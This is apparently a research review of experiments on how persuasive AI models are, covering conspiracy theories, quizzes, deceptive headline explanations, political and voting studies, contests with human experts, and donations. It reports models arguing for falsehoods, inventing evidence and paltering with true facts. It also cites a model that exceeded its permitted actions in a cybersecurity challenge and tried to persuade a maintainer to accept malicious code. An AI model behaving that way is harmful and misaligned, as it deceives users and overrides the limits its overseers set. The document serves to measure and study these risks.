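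*Gemma 2* (Riviere, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) reported a test that Google ran on its own models, measuring how far short conversations moved people's beliefs about simple factual questions, including the one about tomatoes. When the models argued for the correct answer, beliefs moved 18% to 22% towards it, compared with 20% for human persuaders. When they argued for the wrong answer, humans moved beliefs by 23% and the best of the four models by only 9%. Only 100 people took part, and the human figures have margins of 13 and 14 points. Still, testing only honest persuasion would have suggested that the models were as persuasive as people, while testing only false persuasion would have suggested that they could hardly persuade at all. Newer models are much better at persuading people of false answers.

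### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In the four experiments by Costello and colleagues, with 3,996 Americans in total, each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence that it was true. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 out of 100 continued, and they were randomly assigned to a model that argued for or against the theory. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so a model arguing for a theory was nearly always arguing for a falsehood.

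In three of the four experiments, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence on either side. Experiment 1 used a version of GPT-4o after extra training had removed almost all its safeguards, experiment 2 used standard GPT-4o, and experiment 4 compared four newer models from different companies. In experiment 3, standard GPT-4o had to use only accurate claims.

The table shows three of the newer models and all the versions of GPT-4o. Belief changes are in points on the 0–100 scale, and a claim counts as false if the fact-checking model scored it below 40 out of 100 for accuracy.

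| Model | Tried to argue for the theory | False claims when arguing for it | Belief change, arguing for | Belief change, arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 97% | 26.5% | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | 97% | 22.8% | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, accurate claims only | 85% | 5.9% | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 | −25.3 |
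| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 | −18.5 |

When GPT-4o could invent evidence, it promoted the theories about as effectively as it refuted them. If refuting them changed belief more on average, the confidence intervals limit the difference to about 1 point in the first experiment and 3.6 in the second. Costello and colleagues had no control group, but they cite earlier studies with the same method in which belief hardly changed after a chat on an unrelated topic. Belief could still have drifted by a point or so unnoticed, which would have shifted the comparison by twice as much because the drift would add to one effect and subtract from the other.

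In the first experiment, large changes in belief were more common among people who heard the case against their theory, a difference that isn't visible in the averages. Of these people, 16% moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The model that argued for the theories made many people a little more confident in them, while the one that argued against them persuaded a smaller number to give them up almost entirely.

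The share of false claims was a poor predictor of how much people's beliefs changed. Claude's claims were false less than half as often as Gemini's, yet Claude moved people further towards believing the theories. An evaluator who counted only falsehoods would have ranked Gemini as more dangerous than Claude, though three models are too few to establish a pattern.

Participants also trusted AI more after the conversations, even when the model had misled them. In the first experiment, trust rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after a conversation that promoted the theory and by 0.37 after one that opposed it. People found the arguments for the theory stronger and more informative than those against it, and no more biased. This is probably partly because they had picked theories they half believed, so the model promoting the theory agreed with their suspicions while the other challenged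 them. The second experiment gave similar results, although the difference in trust could have been due to chance. The paper also reports that the model opposing the theories got better ratings when all four experiments were combined. That is hard to reconcile with the separate results, which are safer to rely on.

#### Requiring accurate claims

Instructing the model to use only accurate claims made it roughly two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories but barely changed how well it refuted them. The researchers recruited the samples separately, and participants in the third were about eleven years younger on average than those in the second. Age probably doesn't explain the drop, though, because the arguments against the theories worked about as well in both samples.

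Costello and colleagues attribute the drop largely to the conversations, about 15% of the total, in which the model stopped arguing for the theory, often because the accurate facts led it to argue the other way. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. But their figures suggest that this accounts for less than half of the drop. Even when the model did argue for the theory, its effect was only 64% of the standard model's, or between 7 and 8 points. Including the conversations in which it stopped doing so lowered the average to 4.6 points.

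Those 7 or 8 points came mostly from true statements. A model can mention a real government secret from the 1960s, leave out what investigators later found, and let the reader draw the wrong conclusion. This is usually called paltering. In all three GPT-4o experiments, belief in the theories still rose (by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points) in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. A fact-checker going through such a conversation line by line may find nothing to correct, so to catch paltering, researchers also have to judge whether the claims support the conclusion and what the model left out.

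#### GPT-5.2's refusals

GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last experiment, tried to promote the theories in only 21.4% of conversations. It argued against them in 62.5% and explicitly declined to promote them in 15.6%. Only 3.6% of its claims were false, and belief in the theories fell by an average of 14 points, although it was instructed to increase belief.

The other three companies' models also had their default safeguards and complied nearly every time. As with any refusal, the result can't show how convincing GPT-5.2 would be without its safeguards. Costello and colleagues' first experiment avoided that problem by using a model without safeguards, although standard GPT-4o complied just as readily when asked to mislead.

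#### Corrections

When the model had argued for a theory, the correction began with a notice that the AI might have used false or invented information. Participants then talked with a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript and instructions to rebut each false claim. Their belief fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment and 15.4 in the second, ending 5.8 and 3.2 points below where it had started.

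In the last experiment, people who had heard the case against their theory also had the corrective conversation, and their belief in it stayed low, so a second conversation doesn't simply return people to their original view.

These corrections had advantages that most corrections lack. They came within minutes, addressed the exact claims each person had heard, and followed an admission that the source had probably lied. By then participants also knew which answer the researchers considered right. A newspaper correction a month later might be much less effective. Testing this would mean leaving some people misinformed for a month, which is hard to justify for anything more serious than trivia.

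#### What people would post

In the last experiment, participants also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. The researchers published none of the posts. Five language models scored each post on whether it supported or opposed the theory.

Arguing for and against the theory had much less even effects on posts than on belief. After a model argued against the theory, the share of people who would publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would publish one opposing it rose by 22.2. When Claude and Grok argued for the theory, the share who would publish a supporting post rose by only 8.8 and 8.5 points, and either increase could have been due to chance. Gemini had no detectable effect. Even in conversations where the model followed its instructions, arguing against the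 theories changed posts about three times as much as arguing for them.

Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public, because sharing something false can damage their reputation. If so, belief ratings overstate how far a falsehood would spread from the people who hear it first. But the posts were imaginary, and participants knew researchers would read them. Some people may be less cautious among friends who share their suspicions.

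### Questions with known answers

A quiz avoids two problems with measuring whether people come to believe false claims. A conspiracy theory can be almost certainly false even if no one can prove it, and a person who moves from 50 to 60 on a belief scale hasn't clearly made a mistake. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 888 people ten questions on trivia, illusions and forecasts, each with two possible answers.

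Some people took the quiz alone, while others chatted with a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. They paid quiz-takers for right answers and human persuaders when quiz-takers chose the assigned answer. A second experiment tested DeepSeek v3 with a somewhat different set of questions and no human persuaders.

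| Persuader | Correct answers when it argued for the right answer | Correct answers when it argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None (first experiment) | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| None (second experiment) | 75.3% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 83.6% | 57.8% |

The people who took the quiz alone provide a baseline for accuracy without persuasion. Compared with that baseline, Claude's false arguments caused about 15 extra errors per 100 questions, nearly twice as many as the human persuaders caused. The payments also make it less likely that people were just being agreeable, since they lost money each time they went along with a wrong answer.

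Relative to the room it had for each, Claude was clearly more effective at correcting people's quiz answers than at misleading them. It corrected a net 41% of the answers people would have got wrong alone and misled them on a net 22% of those they would have got right. In percentage points, its effect was larger when it misled people (15.1) than when it helped them (12.2), but people who took the quiz alone got only 29.8% of answers wrong, which left much less room to help than to harm. The human persuaders' effects were equal in percentage points (7.8 each way), but they too corrected a larger share of wrong answers (26%) than the share of right answers on which they misled people (11%). Starting belief in the conspiracy experiments averaged close to 50, so the choice of measure matters much less there.

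The quiz also doesn't show why Claude was more persuasive than the humans. Its messages were about five times as long as theirs. Liu and colleagues also statistically linked part of its advantage to words that express total certainty, such as "completely". They treat this finding cautiously, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that the models in their study used such words less than the human persuaders did but were still more persuasive.

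Whether true claims persuade people more than false ones may depend on how much people already know. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with difficult questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. In the first, 123 students each discussed five questions with GPT-4.5. On the last question, which they had been unsure about, the model always argued against their answer. It persuaded 82% of them when it was wrong and 76% when it was right, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

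Across all four experiments, true arguments did better than false ones only when people were already very confident in their answer. This makes sense, because someone who knows nothing about a subject can't check a claim about it. It also limits what the conspiracy experiments can show, because Costello and colleagues deliberately recruited people who were unsure. That made the two groups comparable but may have excluded the people for whom the truth would have mattered most.

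### False explanations of news headlines

A model can also call a true statement false without giving a reason. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested how much an explanation adds to a label's effect on people's beliefs. They asked 589 Americans to rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system labelled the headline true or false, and participants could change their answer. Half the labels were wrong. About half the participants saw only labels, and the rest also saw short explanations written by GPT-3, a model from 2020.

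A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a false explanation increased these effects by another 0.32 and 0.72 points, respectively. Most of the effect therefore came from the label, so a study that tested only labels with explanations would have overstated the effect of the explanations.

Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed ratings more than honest ones did, with a difference of 0.29 points for false headlines and 0.40 for true ones. They suggest this may be because false explanations are more novel or emotional. A simpler possibility is a ceiling effect, since someone who rates a true headline 4 can move only one point towards the truth but three points away from it. The researchers also measured the size of each change but not its direction, so someone who reacted against the AI would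 have counted as persuaded. They hadn't preregistered this comparison, and it is weaker evidence than the comparison between labels with and without explanations.

The study is most useful for testing whether faulty logic makes an explanation less convincing. The researchers broke each explanation into its claims and judged whether those claims, if true, would prove the label right. For example, the fact that a minister faced criticism doesn't prove that he resigned. An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), reports that belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the deceptive explanation had this kind of gap. For true headlines, the difference could have been due to chance. People therefore seem to notice some bad reasoning, even when they can't check the facts.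 People who scored well on a test of careful thinking were no better at resisting false explanations.

The earlier version also included trivia, and one of its examples shows that an answer treated as known can be wrong. The researchers treated "The black box in a plane is black" as true and classed as deceptive an explanation that correctly said the box is bright orange. Anyone who believed that explanation would have been counted as deceived, despite having learned something true. The headline results don't depend on this item.

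### Whether people notice false claims

Asking people whether their conversation partner lied can be a poor way to measure deception, though it is the easiest. Hackenburg and colleagues fact-checked the claims made in contests between AI and expert human persuaders. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate hardly correlated with participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" (r = 0.05). Participants felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones, and both kinds were about equally associated with changes in their views.

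The true correlation is probably somewhat higher. Automated fact-checking makes mistakes, which weaken any correlation. And the question was about lying, so someone who noticed an honest error might still have answered no. But accuracy varied widely between the models in the study, so people had plenty of real differences to detect.

Looking for deception doesn't seem to help people much. *RogueAI* (2026) describes a game in which players question AI agents to find out which one is deceiving them. Players chose correctly in 235 of 415 sessions (56.6%), compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Those who used all eight of their questions did no better than average.

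People are much better at noticing that a model is often wrong if they learn the right answers. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, participants found out after each conversation whether their final answer was correct. Depending on the group, the model was always right, right half the time or always wrong on the first four questions. When the researchers later asked how often it had been wrong, the groups' average answers on a seven-point scale were 3.0, 4.6 and 5.6. But participants couldn't tell why it had been wrong. Those whose model was always wrong at first rated honest mistakes (5.7) about as likely an explanation as instructions to mislead them (5.9).

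Without feedback, people in the later experiments had little idea whether to trust the model. A consistently wrong model persuaded them 48% of the time and a consistently right one 38%. With feedback, the wrong model persuaded them 21% of the time and the right one 67%. Outside a laboratory, people often ask chatbots about things they can't check for months or may never be able to check.

A low rate of complaints about lying is therefore no evidence that a model was truthful, and a high rate is no evidence that people caught it lying, because some people suspect any chatbot that argues with them. Researchers can account for this suspicion by asking the same question of people who heard only honest arguments. If 30% of the misled group and 27% of the honest group say that the model lied, only about three people in a hundred seem to have noticed the deception. It would also help to show people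 particular claims from the conversation and ask which they believe, since answering "Did it lie?" requires both a judgement about facts and a guess about motives.

The ratings are still worth collecting as a measure of trust, which affects whether people come back for more advice. People's later choices may also reveal suspicion. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, some people stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. Afterwards, they followed Claude's advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. The same experience with a human persuader made no detectable difference. Part of the drop may not reflect suspicion, though, because people who catch an error in one answer probably know more about the other questions too.

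## Measuring rational persuasion: arguments, evidence and contests with human experts

Political questions rarely have an answer that a fact-checker can look up, so researchers measure how far people move towards the model's side. Participants rate from 0 to 100 how much they agree with a statement, such as that the government should build more nuclear power stations, before and after a text conversation with a model that argues for it. The effect is how much higher their final ratings are, on average, than those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

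The ratings can't confirm that this is a test of argument, though researchers often treat it as one because the model mostly offers reasons and evidence. A participant could change her rating because she learned something or because the chatbot seemed to know so much.

### Size, training, instructions and personal data

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* describes the largest set of such tests. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 19 models argued with British adults about 707 political issues. The paper reports 76,977 participants, while a summary of the published version, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, gives 42,357, perhaps because many people took part more than once.

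The researchers tested what makes a model more persuasive by varying its size, its post-training, its instructions and what it knew about the participant. They measured size by the computing power used in the model's initial training on text. Post-training is the further training that teaches a model to hold conversations and follow instructions. The table shows how much each change added to the persuasive effect.

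| Change | Added effect (pp) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power, all models | +1.6 |
| Ten times more computing power, models with identical post-training | +1.8 |
| Ten times more computing power, models with their developers' own post-training | +0.3 (not detectable) |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 |
| Choosing the reply with the highest predicted effect, open models | +2.3 |
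| Choosing the reply with the highest predicted effect, models with their developers' own post-training | +0.6 |
| Training on earlier persuasive conversations, open models | +0.3 (not detectable) |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence instead of a basic instruction to persuade | +2.3 |
| Information about the participant | +0.4 |

The effect of size was clearest among open models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way. Commercial models differ in post-training as well as size, and larger ones weren't reliably more persuasive. The newer GPT-4o raised agreement by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok-3 (9.1), although outside estimates suggest that both are much larger. Its lead over the older GPT-4o was slightly larger than the 3.2 points that the overall trend predicts for a hundredfold increase in computing power. That comparison assumes that the trend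 continues far beyond the models tested and that OpenAI changed only the post-training between the two versions.

The researchers also tried to train models specifically for persuasion. Training open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no detectable difference. They had more success with a separate model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the persuader wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the software sent the one predicted to change the person's mind most. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, from about 6 to 9 points, level with the older GPT-4o. A group without access to a leading commercial model could therefore build a fairly good persuader without having to get past a company's safeguards.

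Giving the model personal information about participants did surprisingly little to make it more persuasive, given how much attention political microtargeting has received. Depending on the experiment, the model received the participant's first rating and reasons, and sometimes also details such as age, education and party. None of these versions added more than 1 point. A model without the information could still adapt to what the person wrote, so the comparison measures only the value of having the information in advance.

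Of the eight sets of instructions, the one that emphasised facts and evidence raised agreement most, by 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. Two techniques from political campaigning did worse than the basic instruction: deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the other person's views before arguing, and moral reframing, which ties a position to the listener's own values.

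The instruction to use facts also increased claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with this instruction and fewer than 10 with the others. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The correlation was 0.76, but the estimate was very uncertain, with a plausible range of 0.05 to 0.99.

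### The cost in accuracy

An automated check rated 81% of all the claims as accurate, but the share fell when models made more claims. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Selecting the most persuasive replies also lowered accuracy, by 2.2 percentage points among the open models.

To see how persuasive all the methods could be when combined, the researchers used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations most likely to persuade. These raised agreement by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4 for all conversations. Among people who had disagreed at first, the increase was 26.5 points. The selected conversations contained 22 claims on average, compared with 5.6 overall, and about 30% of their claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% overall.

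This doesn't mean that false claims persuade better. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which helped run the study, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that a model asked for more and more facts may run out of reliable ones and turn to weaker material. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies aren't more compelling than the truth. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it didn't become more persuasive. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a real advantage for lies. Comparing all the conditions in the study gives better evidence. Conditions with more inaccurate claims weren't more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

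### Experiments with voters

People may change their view of a housing policy more readily than their choice between two famous politicians. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested models before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In the US experiment, 2,306 people talked with a model that promoted either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), participants knew the model would try to persuade them.

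Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that chatbots shifted candidate preference by around 2 to 3 points on a 0–100 scale, and that about a third of the shift remained a month later. Opponents moved more than supporters. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that a pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points in about six minutes.

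Lin and colleagues also asked how people would vote if the election were held that day. The share choosing Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after a conversation with a chatbot arguing for her, and the share choosing Trump rose by 1.4 points after a conversation with one arguing for him. Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising changes vote choice by less than one point. The chatbots' advantage over advertising in that election was therefore fairly small, and it is based on what people said straight after the chat.

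The effects were larger in Canada and Poland than in the United States. In Canada, the share of people who said they would vote for Mark Carney was 8.4 points higher among those who talked with the model supporting him than among those who talked with the model supporting his rival, Pierre Poilievre. Support for Poilievre differed by 9.8 points between the same groups. The two equivalent gaps were 9.5 and 6.3 points in Poland, and 3.1 and 2.2 points in the United States. Because the two models argued for opposing candidates, each gap combines a gain in support from one model with a loss from the other.

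In Massachusetts, a model arguing about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs shifted people's views by more than 10 points on the 0–100 scale. The results fit the expectation that people are harder to persuade on choices they have already thought about for months, but the experiments also used different samples and models.

### Contests with human persuaders

A shift of ten points is hard to interpret without knowing what a skilled person would achieve. Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments to find out, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people whose views were the target of persuasion. In the first three, AI models and humans argued for the same ten positions on British policy. The AI models included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, all given the instruction that had worked best in the earlier study, which was to use facts. The control group chatted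 with GPT-4o about a non-political topic.

The researchers recruited skilled human persuaders from three groups. They held a four-round tournament in which 1,154 people from the online panel Prolific competed over three weeks, and took roughly the top tenth who accepted the invitation. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters voted on which policy positions to use, had three weeks' notice, and each received pay for about eight hours of research. The third group was 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers.

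| Human persuaders | Number | Basic pay per hour | Their effect compared with a neutral chat (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people from the panel | 132 | £12 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The four best persuaders in each of the last three groups won prizes of £250 to £1,000. Tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus averaging about £8 per conversation, which increased with their effect relative to AI's. Lack of motivation is therefore a poor explanation for the result.

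The tournament winners were 2.5 points more persuasive than ordinary people, but even the best individual, a debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, 4 points below AI's. This estimate is adjusted towards the group average because each person had only a few conversations, which makes individual results noisy. Without the adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly above AI's at the 5% level, fewer than the roughly 16 that chance alone could have produced.

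The conditions favoured AI in some ways. Human persuaders had to type every message from scratch, because the researchers had disabled pasting to stop them from using a chatbot. They also couldn't start typing until their partner had replied. Canvassers, who usually talk to people on the street or at the door, couldn't use their voices or faces. The result is strong for text conversations between strangers, but it doesn't establish that a model would beat a good canvasser in person or a friend sending a text.

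### Coaching the humans and slowing the AI

Chess players improved by studying the programs that beat them, and debaters might do the same. For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned and spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions, and see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's mind. They could also see what the AI would have written in their place at any point in an old transcript.

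After coaching, the debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims per conversation. Their effect rose by 1.0 point, which could have been due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5). AI's lead shrank from 6.0 to 4.1 points. The 6.0-point figure is larger than the 4.6 in the table because it uses only AI conversations from the same experiment, whereas the table pools all three experiments. No comparison group of debaters returned without coaching, so even the small improvement may have come from practice.

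The researchers then gave the AI human limits. Its messages had to take about 92 seconds and average about 51 words, like those of the debaters. Models are bad at keeping to a word count, so the researchers reset the target every day:

next target = (debaters' average − share of data collected × model's average so far) / (1 − share of data collected)

If a model had averaged 60 words over the first 40% of the conversations, its next target would be (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 45 words. Over the whole experiment, messages averaged 55 words.

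With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The unrestricted AI's advantage therefore seems to come largely from how much and how fast it can write.

The experiment can't separate the effects of length and speed, though. People also rated the slower version 7.5 points more humanlike on a 0–100 scale. Tomaino's experiments suggest that people argue back more when they think their partner is human, which could explain some of the lost advantage.

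### Asking for money

The fourth experiment measured donations. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after their conversation. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI persuader was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

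People who talked to the AI gave 21.3 percentage points more of their bonus, or about 21 pence, than people who had a neutral chat. Those who talked to canvassers gave 6.6 points more than the neutral-chat group. The AI's lead of 14.7 points was large and precisely measured (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1). Hackenburg and colleagues' claim that the AI was "more than 3x" as effective is less certain, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 points.

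AI persuaded more people to give something than the canvassers did (by 6.0 percentage points), but most of its advantage came from larger donations. Giving up part of an unexpected £1 is a real choice, but a much easier one than setting up the monthly payment a charity canvasser might ask for.

Participants then rated their partner on 14 statements about ways of encouraging donations, such as stirring emotions and helping people plan what to do. The AI scored higher on every statement, including several about strategies it had not been told to use. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that people who feel convinced may rate their partner higher on everything.

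### After 5 to 10 months

By the follow-up survey in September 2026, AI's effect on policy opinions had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 pp. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 pp, which was not distinguishable from zero. AI's effect was still larger by 1.5 pp (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 2.4). In the donation experiment, people received another £1 about four and a half months after the first. Neither AI's nor the canvassers' earlier appeal had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

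Shorter follow-ups found that more of the effect remained. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. The effect therefore probably fades steadily rather than collapsing as soon as people leave the survey, although these experiments used different models and issues.

AI kept about 14% of its effect on opinions over time, and the humans 5%. Psychologists have found that opinions tend to last longer when people have thought carefully about the arguments behind them, so AI's effect should have faded faster than the humans' if its long, fast messages left people less time to think. But so little of either effect remained that the comparison is a weak test of how carefully people had thought.

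### Whether people weigh the claims or count them

Claim density predicts the results of these contests well. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The relationship was logarithmic, so going from 5 claims to 10 was associated with about the same gain in persuasion as going from 10 to 20. It also held when only the human groups were compared. After adjusting for the number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no clear difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI.

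They offer three explanations, which their data can't separate. Each claim may add a little to the case. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person, such as a commuter who cares only about electricity prices. Or people may take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing them.

Under the first two explanations, people respond to the content of the claims, which is at least close to rational persuasion. The third is harder to defend as rational persuasion, because El-Sayed and colleagues classify output that exploits people's mental shortcuts as manipulative, and a model could do this with a list of true but nearly irrelevant facts.

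#### Evidence that content matters

The clearest evidence comes from experiments that stopped the model from using facts. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had GPT-4 try to talk people out of conspiracy theories, and changed one feature of the conversation at a time. The standard version reduced belief by 10.9 points on a 0–100 scale. When the model had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, it used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, and belief fell by only 3.8 points. Telling the model to inform people instead of persuading them removed much of its rapport-building, but belief still fell by 11.6 points.

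Lin and colleagues also told some of their models to avoid facts. In Canada, this cut the model's gain in stated votes for Poilievre from 7.2 to 2.5 percentage points. For Carney, and for both candidates in Poland, the instruction made no detectable difference to vote choice.

Two other findings support this. When Hackenburg and colleagues analysed the number of claims and the number of words together, the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion, so people weren't just responding to long messages. In data from an earlier conspiracy experiment, Costello and colleagues found a larger effect on people who said they were willing to revise their beliefs in response to evidence. But participants answered the questions about open-mindedness about 12 days after the conversation, so having changed their minds may have influenced their answers.

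This doesn't rule out the possibility that people are swayed by the number of claims rather than by weighing them. Removing facts from a model's arguments reduces both the evidence to weigh and the number of claims, so it can't show which one matters. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that their instruction removed specific facts, sources and precision together.

#### Evidence that volume matters

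In the contests with human persuaders, the number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims did (75% of the differences between groups, compared with 89%). If people were weighing evidence and could tell good from bad, accurate claims should have accounted for most of the persuasion. But someone who can't check a claim may believe it and reason sensibly from it, so we'd also expect this result from people who think about the content and trust their partner too much.

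In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, some participants found unsourced evidence more credible when it contained statistics. A chatbot that rapidly supplies figures could mislead people in the same way.

AI's advantage over human persuaders was also larger among people who knew less about an issue. It was 7.0 points at the 25th percentile of knowledge and 5.4 at the 75th. Less knowledgeable people may have had more to learn from the extra claims, or been more easily impressed by them.

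#### Evidence against a simple count

The results of the experiment with slower AI are hard to explain by the number of claims alone. Limiting the AI reduced its claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The coached debaters probably made between four and five, since an increase of 1.6 claims was a 54% improvement for them. Yet they were just as persuasive as the limited AI. By the logarithmic pattern, more than twice as many claims should have given the AI a lead of about 3 or 4 points. Either the debaters chose better claims, or they did something else that counting claims doesn't measure.

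Costello and colleagues' experiment with shorter replies raises a similar doubt. These conversations had about half as many words and 17.7 claims instead of 26.2. At 0.3 points per claim, the rate in the 2025 political experiments, having fewer claims should have reduced the effect by about 2.6 points. Instead, belief in the conspiracy theories fell by an estimated 2.7 points more than in the standard version. The 95% credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval, ran from 1.5 points less to 6.9 points more. This result is hard to reconcile with a fixed gain from every claim. It is barely compatible with a logarithmic relationship, which would predict a reduction of about 1.5 points.

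A single written message can also achieve much of a conversation's effect. In *Just the Facts*, one message tailored to the person's theory achieved an estimated 79% of the full conversation's effect. In the political experiments, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message, but they also had room for much more material. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage for interaction over a generic message. The first useful arguments may account for most of the effect, with later ones adding progressively less.

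Treating these studies as interchangeable would overstate the evidence. People arguing about conspiracy theories had given their own reasons for believing them, so the model could rebut those exact reasons. A model arguing about housing policy lacks this information, and making many claims is one way to cover the facts that might matter.

#### Whether people know the aim

Akbulut and colleagues' stricter definition of rational persuasion also requires transparent goals, so even people who weigh every claim may not be experiencing it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) used the same persuasion prompt as the 2025 experiments and 60 of the same issues, and found that disclosing persuasive intent reduces persuasion. Some of the effect in other studies may therefore depend on people not knowing that the chatbot is trying to persuade them. Costello and colleagues found no detectable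 loss of persuasion when they announced the aim in advance, but their study could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 6 or 7 points.

The chatbot in the newer study made 2.0 claims per message, compared with 0.7 in the 2025 experiments, probably because the study used a newer model. If this number keeps rising, it will matter more whether people can weigh that many claims.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

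Costello and colleagues propose varying the amount of evidence separately from its selection. A version for political issues could start by asking a separate group of people to judge, without time pressure, how much each of a large set of true claims bears on the question. Researchers could then assign participants to four conversations of equal length:

| Conversation | Claims it contains |
|---|---|
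| Short case | Five strong claims |
| Long case | The same five, plus 15 more strong claims |
| Padded case | The same five, plus 15 true claims that hardly bear on the question |
| Matched case | Five strong claims chosen to answer the concerns the participant has already described |

If people respond to the number of claims, the padded case should persuade them about as well as the long one. If they judge how strong the claims are, the long case should be more persuasive, and the padding should add nothing or even weaken the case. A matched case that did as well as the long one would suggest that including more claims helps mainly by making it more likely that each person sees the right argument for them. Since every claim would be true, differences in accuracy couldn't explain the result.

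Detecting a 2-point difference between any two of these conversations would take about 882 people in each, or 3,528 in all, by the formula given earlier. Researchers have already run much larger experiments. It would be harder to get a model to keep to its assigned claims while still answering what people say.

Researchers could add a check after the second rating by telling participants that one of the claims was wrong and asking for a third rating. To do this honestly, they would have to plant a false claim and correct it before anyone left. Participants who had weighed the claims should move back further toward their first rating after losing a strong claim than after losing padding, while those impressed only by the length of the list would have little reason to treat the two differently.

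## Measuring actions instead of opinions

Most results on rational persuasion are changes in opinion ratings, but campaigns, charities and attackers usually want people to do something. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes a model that went beyond its permitted actions during a cybersecurity challenge and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The danger depends on whether the maintainer accepts the code, which an opinion scale would measure only indirectly.

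### Why agreement need not lead to action

A woman who becomes convinced that farms treat pigs badly may still not sign a petition about it. She may not want the charity's emails, or she may mean to sign later and forget. Someone else who has believed this for years may sign as soon as anyone asks, without having changed her mind.

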